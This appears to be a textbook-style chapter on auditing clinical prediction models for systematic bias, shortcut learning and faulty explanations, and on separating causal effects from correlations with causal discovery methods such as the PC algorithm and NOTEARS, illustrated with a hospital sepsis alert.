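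In 2025 researchers at Anthropic examined the internal features of an older Claude model as it answered a medical question. They described a pregnant woman with high blood pressure and other symptoms, and asked which further symptom a doctor should ask about. The model suggested disturbed vision. Its active features included one for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that neither the question nor the answer had named. When the researchers suppressed that feature, the model suggested a symptom that fitted a different diagnosis. This result is close to the explanation a doctor would want, because it identifies an unstated diagnosis and confirms that the diagnosis affected the advice.

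The researchers said their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and each one took expert work to interpret. Such studies can help developers find out how a model reaches a diagnosis, and perhaps notice when it does so for a bad reason. They don't yet explain each alert to a nurse, and a hospital offered such explanations should first ask for evidence that they are faithful on cases where the answer is known.

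## Finding systematic bias

Third, the hospital requires the sepsis alert's statement of limits to name every group of patients in which the alert misses more cases. Such a gap is a systematic bias, an error that recurs in the same kind of case. A second score an hour later would catch some of the missed patients if the misses were random, but if the alert misses patients because they take steroids, the second score will probably miss them too.

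Bias can come from at least three sources, and a test for one may not detect the others.

| Source | What goes wrong | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong target | The model predicts something that only stands in for what staff need to know | Compare scores with a better measure of the need, group by group |
| Unrepresentative data | The training data include too few patients of some kind | Compare error rates between groups |
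| Shortcut | The model uses a feature that predicts the label in the training data for reasons that will not hold in use | Change the feature and see whether the output changes |

### When the model predicts the wrong thing

Many US health systems use commercial software to choose patients for programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines one widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically selected patients who scored in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

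Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Excluding race from the algorithm's inputs had not prevented this disparity.

The bias came from the algorithm's target, which was each patient's cost in the following year. The algorithm predicted this about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because they faced barriers to getting care and were treated worse when they sought it. An accurate prediction of cost therefore understated Black patients' health needs.

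To measure the effect, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a selection without the gap, replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those automatically selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. They also trained three new models on the same kind of data, changing only the target.

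| Trained to predict | Share of all costs in the top 3% of patients | Share of active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models look reasonable on the usual measures, but the share of Black patients in the top group almost doubles from the first model to the last.

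The algorithm's maker repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the maker changed the target to an index that combined health and cost, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors' reviews had corrected little of this bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who joined the programme. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the sickest in each band. The doctors could see more of each patient's record than the score alone, but the score still largely determined who got help.

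Ordinary validation is unlikely to catch a wrong target. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have passed a conventional check as a reliable, well-measured quantity. A buyer also has to ask whether the target is an appropriate stand-in for patients' outcomes or needs. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* puts this question first among its checks.

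A sepsis model trained on recorded diagnoses, as Epic's first version was, will tend to miss sepsis in groups where doctors often miss it, and a test on the same records will not reveal the problem. Suppose the records show 20 septic patients in a group and the alert caught 6 of them, a sensitivity of 30%. If doctors and the alert both missed another 10, the true sensitivity is 6 out of 30, or 20%. Finding such missed cases requires a clinical review of patients without an alert, sampled from every group.

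### Too few patients of one kind

Training minimises the average error, and fitting a group that makes up 2% of the cases lowers that average only slightly. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested a model on three large collections of chest X-rays. The model did better on men than on women in all three and worst on patients under 40, who made up between 6% and 32% of the images. Its F1 score for these younger patients, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1, was lowest (0.34) in the collection with the smallest share of them and highest (0.62) in the one with the largest.

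A shortage of data could explain this pattern, but F1 also falls when a disease is rarer. The sepsis alert has an F1 score of 0.43 where 10% of patients have sepsis, but with the same sensitivity and specificity it would score 0.15 where 2% do. The audit also found a higher balanced error rate among the young, which is better evidence of a real gap because this measure averages the rates of missed cases and false alarms and doesn't depend on how common the disease is.

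Another 2025 audit, *From Detection to Mitigation*, found average gaps in the area under the precision-recall curve of 1.6 points between the sexes, 4.1 between age groups and 8.7 between racial groups across four chest conditions. This measure also depends on how common each condition is, so differences in prevalence may explain part of the gaps. Unreliable labels were probably not a major cause, since radiologists disagreed about the images at similar rates in every group.

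A fixed threshold gives a clearer comparison. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* describes an audit by Glocker and colleagues, who set each model's threshold to give an overall false-positive rate of 20%. They then subtracted each group's false-positive rate from its sensitivity. For detecting fluid around the lungs, this difference was 10.7–11.6% lower for Black patients than the average across groups. For recognising X-rays with no abnormality, it was 6.8–7.8% lower for women.

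Systematic bias may affect groups defined by clinical characteristics. *Beyond overall accuracy* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reviews software that screens X-rays for tuberculosis. The software is more likely to miss the disease in patients without symptoms and in some patients with HIV, because it can be harder to see on their X-rays. It also raises more false alarms in people who have had tuberculosis before. An audit by age, sex and ethnic group alone could miss both problems.

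### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

*Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes networks trained to detect pneumonia on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested on X-rays from Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

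| Test images for the network trained on both hospitals | AUC |
|---|---|
| Mount Sinai and NIH together | 0.931 |
| Mount Sinai alone | 0.805 |
| NIH alone | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

The result from the mixed test was misleadingly high. Because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai, a network could do well on the mixed test by recognising the hospital. A rule that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, regardless of what the lungs showed, had an AUC of 0.861. Another network could identify which hospital an image came from more than 99.9% of the time, partly from the metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right.

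Zech and colleagues confirmed that the difference in pneumonia rates was responsible by building training sets that differed only in how the cases were divided between Mount Sinai and NIH. When the pneumonia rate was 5% at both hospitals, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. Across the whole study, performance was significantly worse at outside hospitals in only three of five comparisons.

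Training at a single hospital would not necessarily solve the problem. At Mount Sinai, the wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could tell the two apart every time. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards.

Shortcuts were even easier to learn in the COVID-19 pandemic, because many developers took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2020; journal version 2021). Their networks had an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on images from elsewhere. Since an AUC of 0.5 is chance, the networks lost about half of their apparent ability on the outside images. Training on images from a single region of Spain did not help, as the AUC was 0.995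 on images from that region and 0.70 on images from elsewhere.

DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the shortcuts using saliency maps, which often highlighted the left-right markers and the edges of the image as well as the lungs. To test whether the markers affected the network's output, they swapped them between a positive and a negative image. The network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had much less effect.

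Some shortcuts also work at other hospitals. For example, if more men than women have COVID-19 at both the training hospital and a new one, a network that can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray can use it to predict the disease at both. A good result at a new hospital therefore doesn't prove that a model is detecting the disease.

Recent audits have found shortcuts in newer kinds of model. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested models that learn from images paired with text. All but one were better at detecting a collapsed lung when the image showed a chest drain, which doctors insert to treat it. Doctors have already diagnosed patients who have a drain, so these models may miss the untreated patients they are supposed to find. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites research that compared networks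 of different designs on four collections of X-rays. No design performed consistently when the source of the images changed, which suggests that the data matter more than the type of network.

Developers can look for some shortcuts before they train a model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tests whether small networks can predict COVID-19 from only a feature such as an image's sharpness or contrast. The networks could do this on a popular public dataset, but not on three datasets that medical professionals had curated. A model trained on the public dataset could therefore use these features too. DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that every hospital in a study should contribute both positive and negative cases, which would remove the simplest shortcut.

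### Auditing the sepsis alert

An audit for systematic bias can follow five steps:

1. Choose the groups before looking at the results.
2. Compare error rates between them, with an interval for each.
3. Search for failing groups that nobody named.
4. Alter inputs that should not matter and see whether the output changes.
5. Test the model at a new site.

Suppose the hospital starts with age, because older patients with sepsis often have no fever. Among the 100 septic patients, the alert caught 54 of the 80 who were under age 80 (67.5%) but only 6 of the 20 who were older (30%). The hospital could not see this gap from the overall sensitivity of 60%.

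With so few older patients, the estimate is rough. The 95% interval for the alert's sensitivity in this group runs from about 15% to 52%, compared with 57% to 77% in the younger group. The alert almost certainly does worse for older patients, but the gap could be anywhere from about 13 to 56 points. With 200 older septic patients and the same 30% result, the interval would narrow to 24–37%. The hospital would need records from about 10,000 patients to find that many, so it should warn staff about the gap before measuring it precisely.

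An analyst can search for groups that had not been specified in advance by training a small decision tree to predict which septic patients the alert will miss. Searching many groups produces false leads. If the hospital compared 20 groups for which the alert worked equally well, there would be about a 64% chance that at least one would appear significantly different at the usual 5% level. The analyst should therefore search in one set of records and check any finding in another.

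The search would probably identify steroid use, since 30 of the 40 missed patients were taking steroids. Suppose a total of 36 septic patients were taking them.

| Septic patients caught | Under 80 | 80 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Taking steroids | 4 of 22 (18%) | 2 of 14 (14%) |
| Not taking steroids | 50 of 58 (86%) | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| All | 54 of 80 (67.5%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |

Steroids account for about three-quarters of the gap between the age groups, because 70% of the older septic patients take them and only 28% of the younger ones do. A warning about steroids would cover 12 of the 14 older patients the alert missed. The statement should still name the older group, because this is required and because the six older patients not taking steroids are too few to rule out a separate problem.

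The fourth step tests for shortcuts. The first version of Epic's sepsis model appeared to pick up doctors' suspicions from the tests they ordered, and this alert might do the same. The analyst could delete all test orders from the records of the 60 patients with correct alerts and run the model again. If 25 of the alerts disappeared, those 25 depended on a doctor having already ordered a test. The result needs some caution, since a very sick patient with no test orders may be unlike anyone in the training data. For models that read images, tools such as *RoentMod* (2025) can make similar edits.

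In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, Kusner and Loftus (2020) suggest a similar test for people who recommend treatments online, in which they are sent two patient profiles that differ only in a name associated with an ethnic group. The same test would work on a model that reads free text. Kusner and Loftus warn that such experiments can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of ethnicity are as easy to change as a name.

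A test at a new site can reveal failures that the earlier steps missed. *NeuroPlast* describes a skin-cancer model trained on images from Vienna that detected 45.2% of melanomas in Vienna but only 18.6% in Barcelona. Its overall accuracy fell much less, from 81.7% to 65.2%, so a buyer who asked only about accuracy would have underestimated the danger. The drop could be due to a shortcut, a different mix of patients or different cameras, and the hospital would have to go back to the other steps to find the cause.

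### Why the fairness measures conflict

A supplier's promise that the alert is "equally accurate" for two groups could mean several things. A nurse reading an alert cares most about the positive predictive value, a patient with sepsis about the sensitivity, and a patient without sepsis about the false-positive rate, or chance of a false alarm. If sepsis is more common in one group than in the other, an imperfect alert can't be equal on all three.

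Let $p$ be the share of a group with sepsis, $s$ the sensitivity and $PPV$ the positive predictive value. Correct alerts make up a share $sp$ of the group. For each correct alert there are $(1-PPV)/PPV$ false ones, and these all fall on the $1-p$ who don't have sepsis. The false-positive rate is therefore

$$FPR = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-PPV}{PPV}\cdot s.$$

Alexandra Chouldechova published this relationship in 2017 in work on predicting reoffending. Once $s$ and $PPV$ are fixed, the false-positive rate depends only on how common the condition is. Here are two groups of 1,000 patients for whom the alert has a sensitivity of 60% and a positive predictive value of 33%:

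| | 10% have sepsis | 20% have sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Septic patients | 100 | 200 |
| Correct alerts | 60 | 120 |
| False alerts | 120 | 240 |
| Patients without sepsis | 900 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 13% | 30% |

Patients without sepsis in the second group are more than twice as likely to get a false alert. If a better model cut their false-alert rate to 13% and kept the sensitivity at 60%, it would raise only 107 false alerts in that group, and 53% of its alerts there would be correct. The share of alerts that are correct would then differ between the groups.

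In 2016, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result for risk scores. Unless the two groups have equal rates of sepsis or the predictions are perfect, a score cannot meet all three of these conditions: it is calibrated in both groups, septic patients have the same average score in both groups, and patients without sepsis have the same average score in both groups. No improvement in the training method can avoid this.

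The hospital therefore has to choose which measure to hold equal and publish the others. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the health of patients with the same score, because the score determined who got help. For sepsis, a missed case is usually worse than a false alarm, so sensitivity is a sensible choice. The hospital could make sensitivity more equal by lowering the alert threshold for older patients, but those patients would then have more false alarms and perhaps more unnecessary antibiotics. Equal sensitivity also guarantees little if doctors under-diagnose sepsis in one of the groups, because the recorded cases then omit patients who had it.

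### Can explanations reveal a bias nobody suspected?

Audits work best when someone already suspects bias involving a particular feature or group. Suppliers sometimes present explanations as a way to find biases that nobody suspects, and this has worked in well-known cases. Heat maps showed that an image classifier was using a copyright watermark to recognise horses, and a readable model revealed a misleading association between asthma and a lower risk of death in pneumonia patients.

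In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this by deliberately building faulty models. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to all the training images in one category, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the feature to other images changed its prediction to that category more than 85% of the time.

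They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Only some participants were warned about possible false signals. The table gives the median answers for the faulty models, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

| What participants saw | Not warned | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
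| A map of important pixels | 3 | 3 |
| The most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| The importance of named concepts | 3 | 2 |

Explanations made people somewhat less willing to recommend a faulty model, but the only group that clearly rejected it had been warned and was given explanations based on named concepts. This method measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user supplies, such as "hospital tag", so it can't detect reliance on a concept nobody has thought of.

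The maps also often highlighted the tag when the model did not use it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, which has no object to highlight. Adebayo and colleagues tested only image models, and a list of 20 named inputs may be easier to check than a map of pixels.

Other researchers are more hopeful. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to score explanation methods and argues that some may detect false signals that nobody knows about. The COVID-19 study also supports using explanations, because saliency maps pointed to the markers. But DeGrave and colleagues already had a reason to look, because performance had fallen sharply on outside images, and they confirmed the finding by editing the images. In the pneumonia study, Zech and colleagues had to look through the images to discover that one department's were stored with inverted colours.

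Newer work compares explanations between groups or examines a model's internal layers. *From Detection to Mitigation* used SHAP to compare groups and found that some of the same internal features pushed predictions of an enlarged heart in opposite directions. This can alert a developer to a difference, but the features have no names, so a doctor can't tell whether the difference is medically reasonable. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* found that shortcuts spread across an image, such as noise, appear in a network's early layers, while local ones, such as a red square, appear in later layers. A developer who checks only one layer could miss some shortcuts.

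The hospital can test a supplier's claim that "explanations let clinicians spot bias" in the same way. It can ask for a version of the alert with a planted fault, such as a higher predicted risk for every patient whose blood sample went to one laboratory. It then shows staff the explanations without mentioning the fault and counts how many report it. It should also include a version without the fault, because staff who distrust every model would otherwise appear to be good at finding bias.

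## Separating causes from correlations

A model can pass every audit for bias and still be a poor guide to treatment. Its predictions reflect what happened to past patients under the care they received. A doctor choosing a treatment needs to know its causal effect, which is the difference between what would happen to this patient with it and without it.

### Forecasts and recommendations

A forecast needs only a correlation that lasts. For example, a falling barometer predicts rain, even though moving its needle would not change the weather. A recommendation to act also needs a causal claim, because it implies that the action will change the outcome.

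Let $X$ stand for what staff know about a patient, and let $Y$ be 1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise. A forecast estimates $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$, the share of similar patients who die under the usual mix of treatments. A decision about one treatment depends on two other quantities: $\mathbb{E}[Y(1) \mid X]$, the risk if all such patients received it, and $\mathbb{E}[Y(0) \mid X]$, the risk if none did. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the term "counterfactual risk prediction" for models that estimate these risks separately.

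The sepsis alert only predicts sepsis. A doctor who responds by giving antibiotics also relies on the causal claim that antibiotics help patients with sepsis, and the evidence for that claim comes from elsewhere. The supplier would need evidence about how fluid affects patients like the one being treated if it changed the message from "possible sepsis" to "give two litres of fluid".

A hospital can't tell from accuracy figures which kind of model it has, or whether that model is suitable for decisions about starting a drug. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) labels each of its models by the question it answers and reports how well each one ranks patients by risk. Among women, the scores were similar: 0.869 for the ordinary forecast, 0.880 for the models of risk without blood-pressure drugs, and 0.868 to 0.871 for the models of risk on current treatment.

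The supplier therefore has to state which decision a prediction model supports and how it handles treatments that patients were already taking, were just starting or might start later, as *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) recommends. Developers seldom do this. A review of models for patients on ECMO, a machine that takes over from the heart and lungs, found that all 58 studies used data only from patients who had received it, yet the stated main aim of 11 was to help decide who should receive it.

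### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a US project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical model. But another method, which produced readable rules, had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

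In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that it lowered their risk below that of the others. A hospital that treated asthma as a sign of low risk and sent these patients home would have taken away the care that protected them. The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have corrected it, but they had no way of knowing what else needed correcting, so they chose logistic regression.

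Invented figures show how the reversal happens:

| | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Receive intensive care | 90% | 10% |
| Die with intensive care | 5% | 3% |
| Die without it | 20% | 12% |
| Die overall | 6.5% | 11.1% |

The overall death rate for patients with asthma is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%, and for the others it is 0.1 × 3% + 0.9 × 12% = 11.1%. Patients with asthma are more likely to die whichever care they get, but they die less often overall because most of them get intensive care. Intensive care also helps them more, lowering their risk by 15 percentage points compared with 9 for the others. A hospital with 100 spare intensive-care beds would prevent 15 deaths by giving them to patients with asthma, compared with 9 by giving them to the patients with the higher forecast.

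Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model to the records of 14,199 patients from the same project. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (an AUC of 0.857 against 0.843). In this model too, asthma lowered the predicted risk. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, perhaps for the same reason. Caruana and colleagues point out that an expert can delete the asthma term or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk.

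Deleting the asthma term stops the model from favouring the wrong patients, but it doesn't make the predicted risk correct. If one patient in ten in the invented hospital has asthma, 10.6% of all patients die. A model that ignored asthma would predict that risk for a patient who faces a 20% risk at home. To estimate the 20%, the developer needs to know who received intensive care, and must assume that within each group the patients who received it were no sicker than those who didn't. In practice doctors send the sickest patients to intensive care, so the developer also has to adjust for how sick each patient was.

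The unrepaired pneumonia model is still suitable for some purposes. In a talk, Caruana (2022) said it was good for health insurers, who want to know how many patients will die under normal care, but needed repair before anyone used it to choose treatments.

### Why a feature attribution is not a cause

In the invented hospital, a faithful attribution, such as a Shapley value, would show that asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk by about four percentage points. This correctly describes the model, but it would mislead a doctor who took it as a fact about asthma.

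A cardiovascular risk model from New Zealand, developed on more than 400,000 patients, shows how dangerous it could be to mistake correlations for causes. Van Geloven and colleagues entered the details of a woman who smokes and takes medication for high blood pressure, and the model put her five-year risk of cardiovascular disease at 11%. When they changed only the entry for medication, the predicted risk fell to 8%. This is probably because doctors prescribe these drugs to people with a history of high blood pressure, which raises their risk but isn't included in the model. A counterfactual explanation that the model would have given her a lower risk without the drug would be true, but it might lead a reader to conclude that she should stop taking it.

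Another model, based on the records of more than 17 million adults in the UK, estimated a lower risk of dying from COVID-19 for current smokers than for non-smokers. It also included lung disease, which smoking causes, so it attributed some of the harm of smoking to lung disease. The model's developers warned against reading the figures as causal effects. Even so, according to van Geloven and colleagues, the result almost led France to leave smokers out of its measures to protect vulnerable people.

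More data and more powerful models don't solve the problem. A larger network would estimate the association between the medication and heart disease more precisely, but that association would still not be the medication's effect.

### Accurate forecasts that cause harm

A forecast can lead to worse treatment and become more accurate as a result. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with end-stage cancer, because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model to predict who will survive for six months and treats only those with good prospects. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so they lose the treatment. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has stopped treating the patients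 who benefited. Here is the example with invented numbers:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing tumour, alive at six months | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Slow-growing tumour, alive at six months | 70 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
| AUC of the model | 0.65 | 0.75 |

Twenty more patients die within six months, and the AUC rises because the model had predicted that they would do badly. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would think the model was a success.

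A model's AUC can also fall because the model is useful, as when it predicts who will have a heart attack and doctors then prevent many of those heart attacks. Van Amsterdam and colleagues worked out what a change in AUC means in a simple case, where a hospital that used to treat everyone or no one now decides whom to treat by a single yes-or-no feature.

| Who gets treated now | Who got treated before | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
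|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a high risk of a bad outcome | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

They also proved that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, then either treatment has not changed or it has changed only for patients on whom it has no effect. Stable calibration is therefore a bad sign in a model meant to improve the outcome it predicts. The calibration requirement for the sepsis alert still holds, because the alert mostly predicts whether a patient already has sepsis, and later treatment cannot change whether that prediction was right.

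van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which some caregivers, chosen at random, have access to the model and others don't. The difference between their patients' outcomes shows whether using the model helps. Comparing outcomes before and after installation is weaker evidence because other things may have changed at the same time.

### Causal graphs

When nobody has run a trial, researchers can use causal discovery to try to infer from records which variables cause which, under stated assumptions. This produces a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first would change the second even if everything else in the graph stayed fixed.

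The main clue is conditional independence. Two variables are independent if knowing one tells you nothing about the other, and conditionally independent if this becomes true once a third variable is held fixed, for example by looking only at patients who are equally ill. Three variables can be linked in three basic ways:

| Structure | Arrows | A and C overall | A and C with B held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
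| Chain | A → B → C | Related | Independent |
| Fork | A ← B → C | Related | Independent |
| Collider | A → B ← C | Independent | Related |

The chain and the fork leave the same traces in the data. Suppose that patients who receive a certain drug die more often, but that among equally ill patients the drug makes no difference. In a chain, the drug makes patients more ill and the illness kills them, so doctors should stop using it. In a fork, doctors give the drug to patients who are already more ill, so stopping it would save nobody. The probabilities for the two structures are identical:

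$$P(A)\,P(B \mid A)\,P(C \mid B) = P(B)\,P(A \mid B)\,P(C \mid B),$$

because $P(A)\,P(B \mid A)$ and $P(B)\,P(A \mid B)$ are two ways of writing the probability of A and B together. No number of patients can separate the two structures, although a timestamp might, if it shows that the patients were already ill when they received the drug.

A collider, by contrast, is a shared effect of two variables. In a hypothetical group of 400 patients, half have a urinary catheter, and half of those with a catheter and half of those without take steroids. Sepsis develops in 2 of the 100 patients with neither, 20 of the 100 with only a catheter, 20 of the 100 with only steroids, and 36 of the 100 with both. Across all 400 patients, catheters and steroids are unrelated. Among the septic patients, 64% of those with a catheter take steroids (36 of 56), compared with 91% of those without one (20 of 22),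 because steroids are a more likely explanation for sepsis when there is no catheter. Catheters and steroids are therefore unrelated overall but related once sepsis is fixed, and this pattern identifies sepsis as a collider.

Controlling for a collider can also mislead. The COVID-19 model held lung disease fixed, but smoking is only one cause of lung disease. Among people with lung disease, non-smokers are more likely than smokers to have some other cause, such as a genetic weakness, which might also make COVID-19 more deadly. This could make smokers look safer by comparison.

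### The PC algorithm

The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, builds a graph from tests of independence. Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, demonstrate it on a graph of four variables, which could stand for a catheter, steroids, sepsis and a high lactate level in the blood. Suppose that catheters and steroids each raise the risk of sepsis, and that sepsis raises lactate. The algorithm sees only the records and proceeds as follows:

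1. Connect every pair of variables, which gives six lines with no arrowheads.
2. Remove the line between any two variables that are independent. Catheters and steroids are, so five lines remain.
3. Remove the line between any two variables that become independent when a third is held fixed. Once sepsis is fixed, lactate is unrelated to both catheters and steroids, so three lines remain, all of them ending at sepsis. In a larger graph, the algorithm goes on to hold two variables fixed, then three, and so on.
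4. Look for colliders. Catheters and steroids both connect to sepsis but not to each other, and they were independent without holding sepsis fixed. The arrows must therefore run from catheters and steroids to sepsis.
5. Work out the remaining directions. An arrow from lactate to sepsis would create another collider, and catheters and lactate would then have been independent in step 2. They were not, so the arrow runs from sepsis to lactate.

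Here the algorithm recovers the whole graph. In many other cases it leaves some lines without arrowheads because the data fit both directions. The output then represents a Markov equivalence class, a set of graphs that all imply the same independences. A supplier who shows a hospital a graph with an arrow on every line should be able to explain which arrows came from the data and which from further assumptions.

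### What has to be true

The PC algorithm finds the right class of graphs only if several assumptions hold. One is that the graph has no loops, so it can't represent a cycle in which pain disturbs sleep and poor sleep worsens pain. Three other assumptions cause more trouble in practice.

The PC algorithm assumes **no hidden common cause**, which means the records must include every variable that affects two or more of the others. If frail patients are more likely both to have a catheter and to develop sepsis, and nobody records frailty, PC may draw an arrow from catheters to sepsis even if catheters don't cause sepsis. *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) describes this assumption as "inevitably violated", since nobody can observe everything.

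The **faithfulness** assumption is that variables are independent only because of the structure of the graph, not because two effects happen to cancel out. If a drug prevents five deaths in every 100 patients by fighting infection and causes five by damaging the kidneys, the drug and death look unrelated. The PC algorithm would remove the line between them, although the drug affects survival in two ways.

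Causal discovery needs enough data for its tests of independence to be reliable. The proofs assume that every test gives the right answer, as *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) states. A model with 20 inputs has 190 pairs to test in the first round alone. If all of them were independent, about nine or ten would still look related at the usual 5% level. One wrong test can affect the entire graph, because later steps build on earlier ones (*Causal discovery methods in psychological research*). In a health-care study, *See Me, Believe Me* (2024), the connections and arrows changed when the researchers raised the significance level from 1% to 5% or 10%.

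PC also gives no confidence interval for the graph. A developer can rerun it on many random halves of the records and report how often each arrow appears, but an arrow caused by a hidden common cause may appear every time.

### Other algorithms

Fast causal inference (FCI) drops the assumption that there are no hidden common causes. It marks the end of a line with a circle where the data can't determine the direction, and draws a double-headed arrow where two variables must share a hidden cause. In the four-variable example, it would leave a circle at the catheter end of the line to sepsis, since a hidden cause such as frailty could explain the link. It could still rule out a hidden common cause of sepsis and lactate, because such a cause would leave catheters and lactate related even with sepsis held fixed. An FCI graph supports fewer conclusions than a PC graph, but those conclusions are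 easier to defend.

Score-based methods search for the graph that fits the data best, with a penalty for complexity. The best-known, greedy equivalence search (GES), starts with no arrows, keeps adding the one that most improves the score until no addition helps, and then removes any that are not needed. With unlimited data, it reaches the same equivalence class as PC. It also assumes no hidden common causes, so researchers have combined it with FCI to make GFCI.

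Continuous optimisation replaces this step-by-step search with a single calculation. NOTEARS, published in 2018, gives every possible arrow a weight and adjusts all the weights together. If $\mathbf{X}$ holds the data on $n$ patients and $d$ variables, and $W$ holds the weights, it solves

$$\min_W \frac{1}{n}\lVert \mathbf{X} - \mathbf{X}W \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \operatorname{tr}\!\left(e^{W \circ W}\right) = d.$$

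The first part measures how badly each variable's causes predict it, and the second is a condition that holds only when the arrows form no loops. This formulation makes large graphs easier to handle. Its weakness, shown in later tests, is that the prediction error depends on the units of measurement.

Unlike PC, some methods can tell cause from effect in a single pair of variables because they assume more about the data. LiNGAM assumes that relationships are linear and that the random variation doesn't follow a bell curve. Under these assumptions, if a developer fits a line in each direction, the errors are independent of the predictor only in the true causal direction. Glymour and colleagues note that the closer the variation is to a bell curve, the harder it is to tell the directions apart.

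### Tests against known answers

To test an algorithm, researchers need data whose true graph they know, so they usually simulate it. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, showed that the variances in common simulations reveal the variables' causal order. Each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus random noise, so variance tends to increase along the arrows. If A has a variance of 1, B is 1.5 times A plus noise with a variance of 1, and C depends on B in the same way, then the variance of B is 3.25 and that of C is 8.3. Sorting these variables from lowest to highest variance puts causes before their effects.

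Reisach and colleagues measured how often a cause has a lower variance than its effect. The proportion averaged more than 0.94 in their simulated graphs, compared with 0.5 expected by chance. They wrote a deliberately naive method that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. It matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two methods based on continuous optimization. When they rescaled every variable to the same variance, NOTEARS and GOLEM failed to find the true graph or even its equivalence class.

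In real data, a variable's variance depends on its units. Converting a patient's temperature from Celsius to Fahrenheit multiplies its variance by 3.24 without changing its causes. On a well-known set of protein measurements, variance agreed with the accepted causal order only 57% of the time. A hospital should therefore ask whether an algorithm's test data were rescaled, although Reisach and colleagues found that rescaled simulations can still contain other clues to the causal order.

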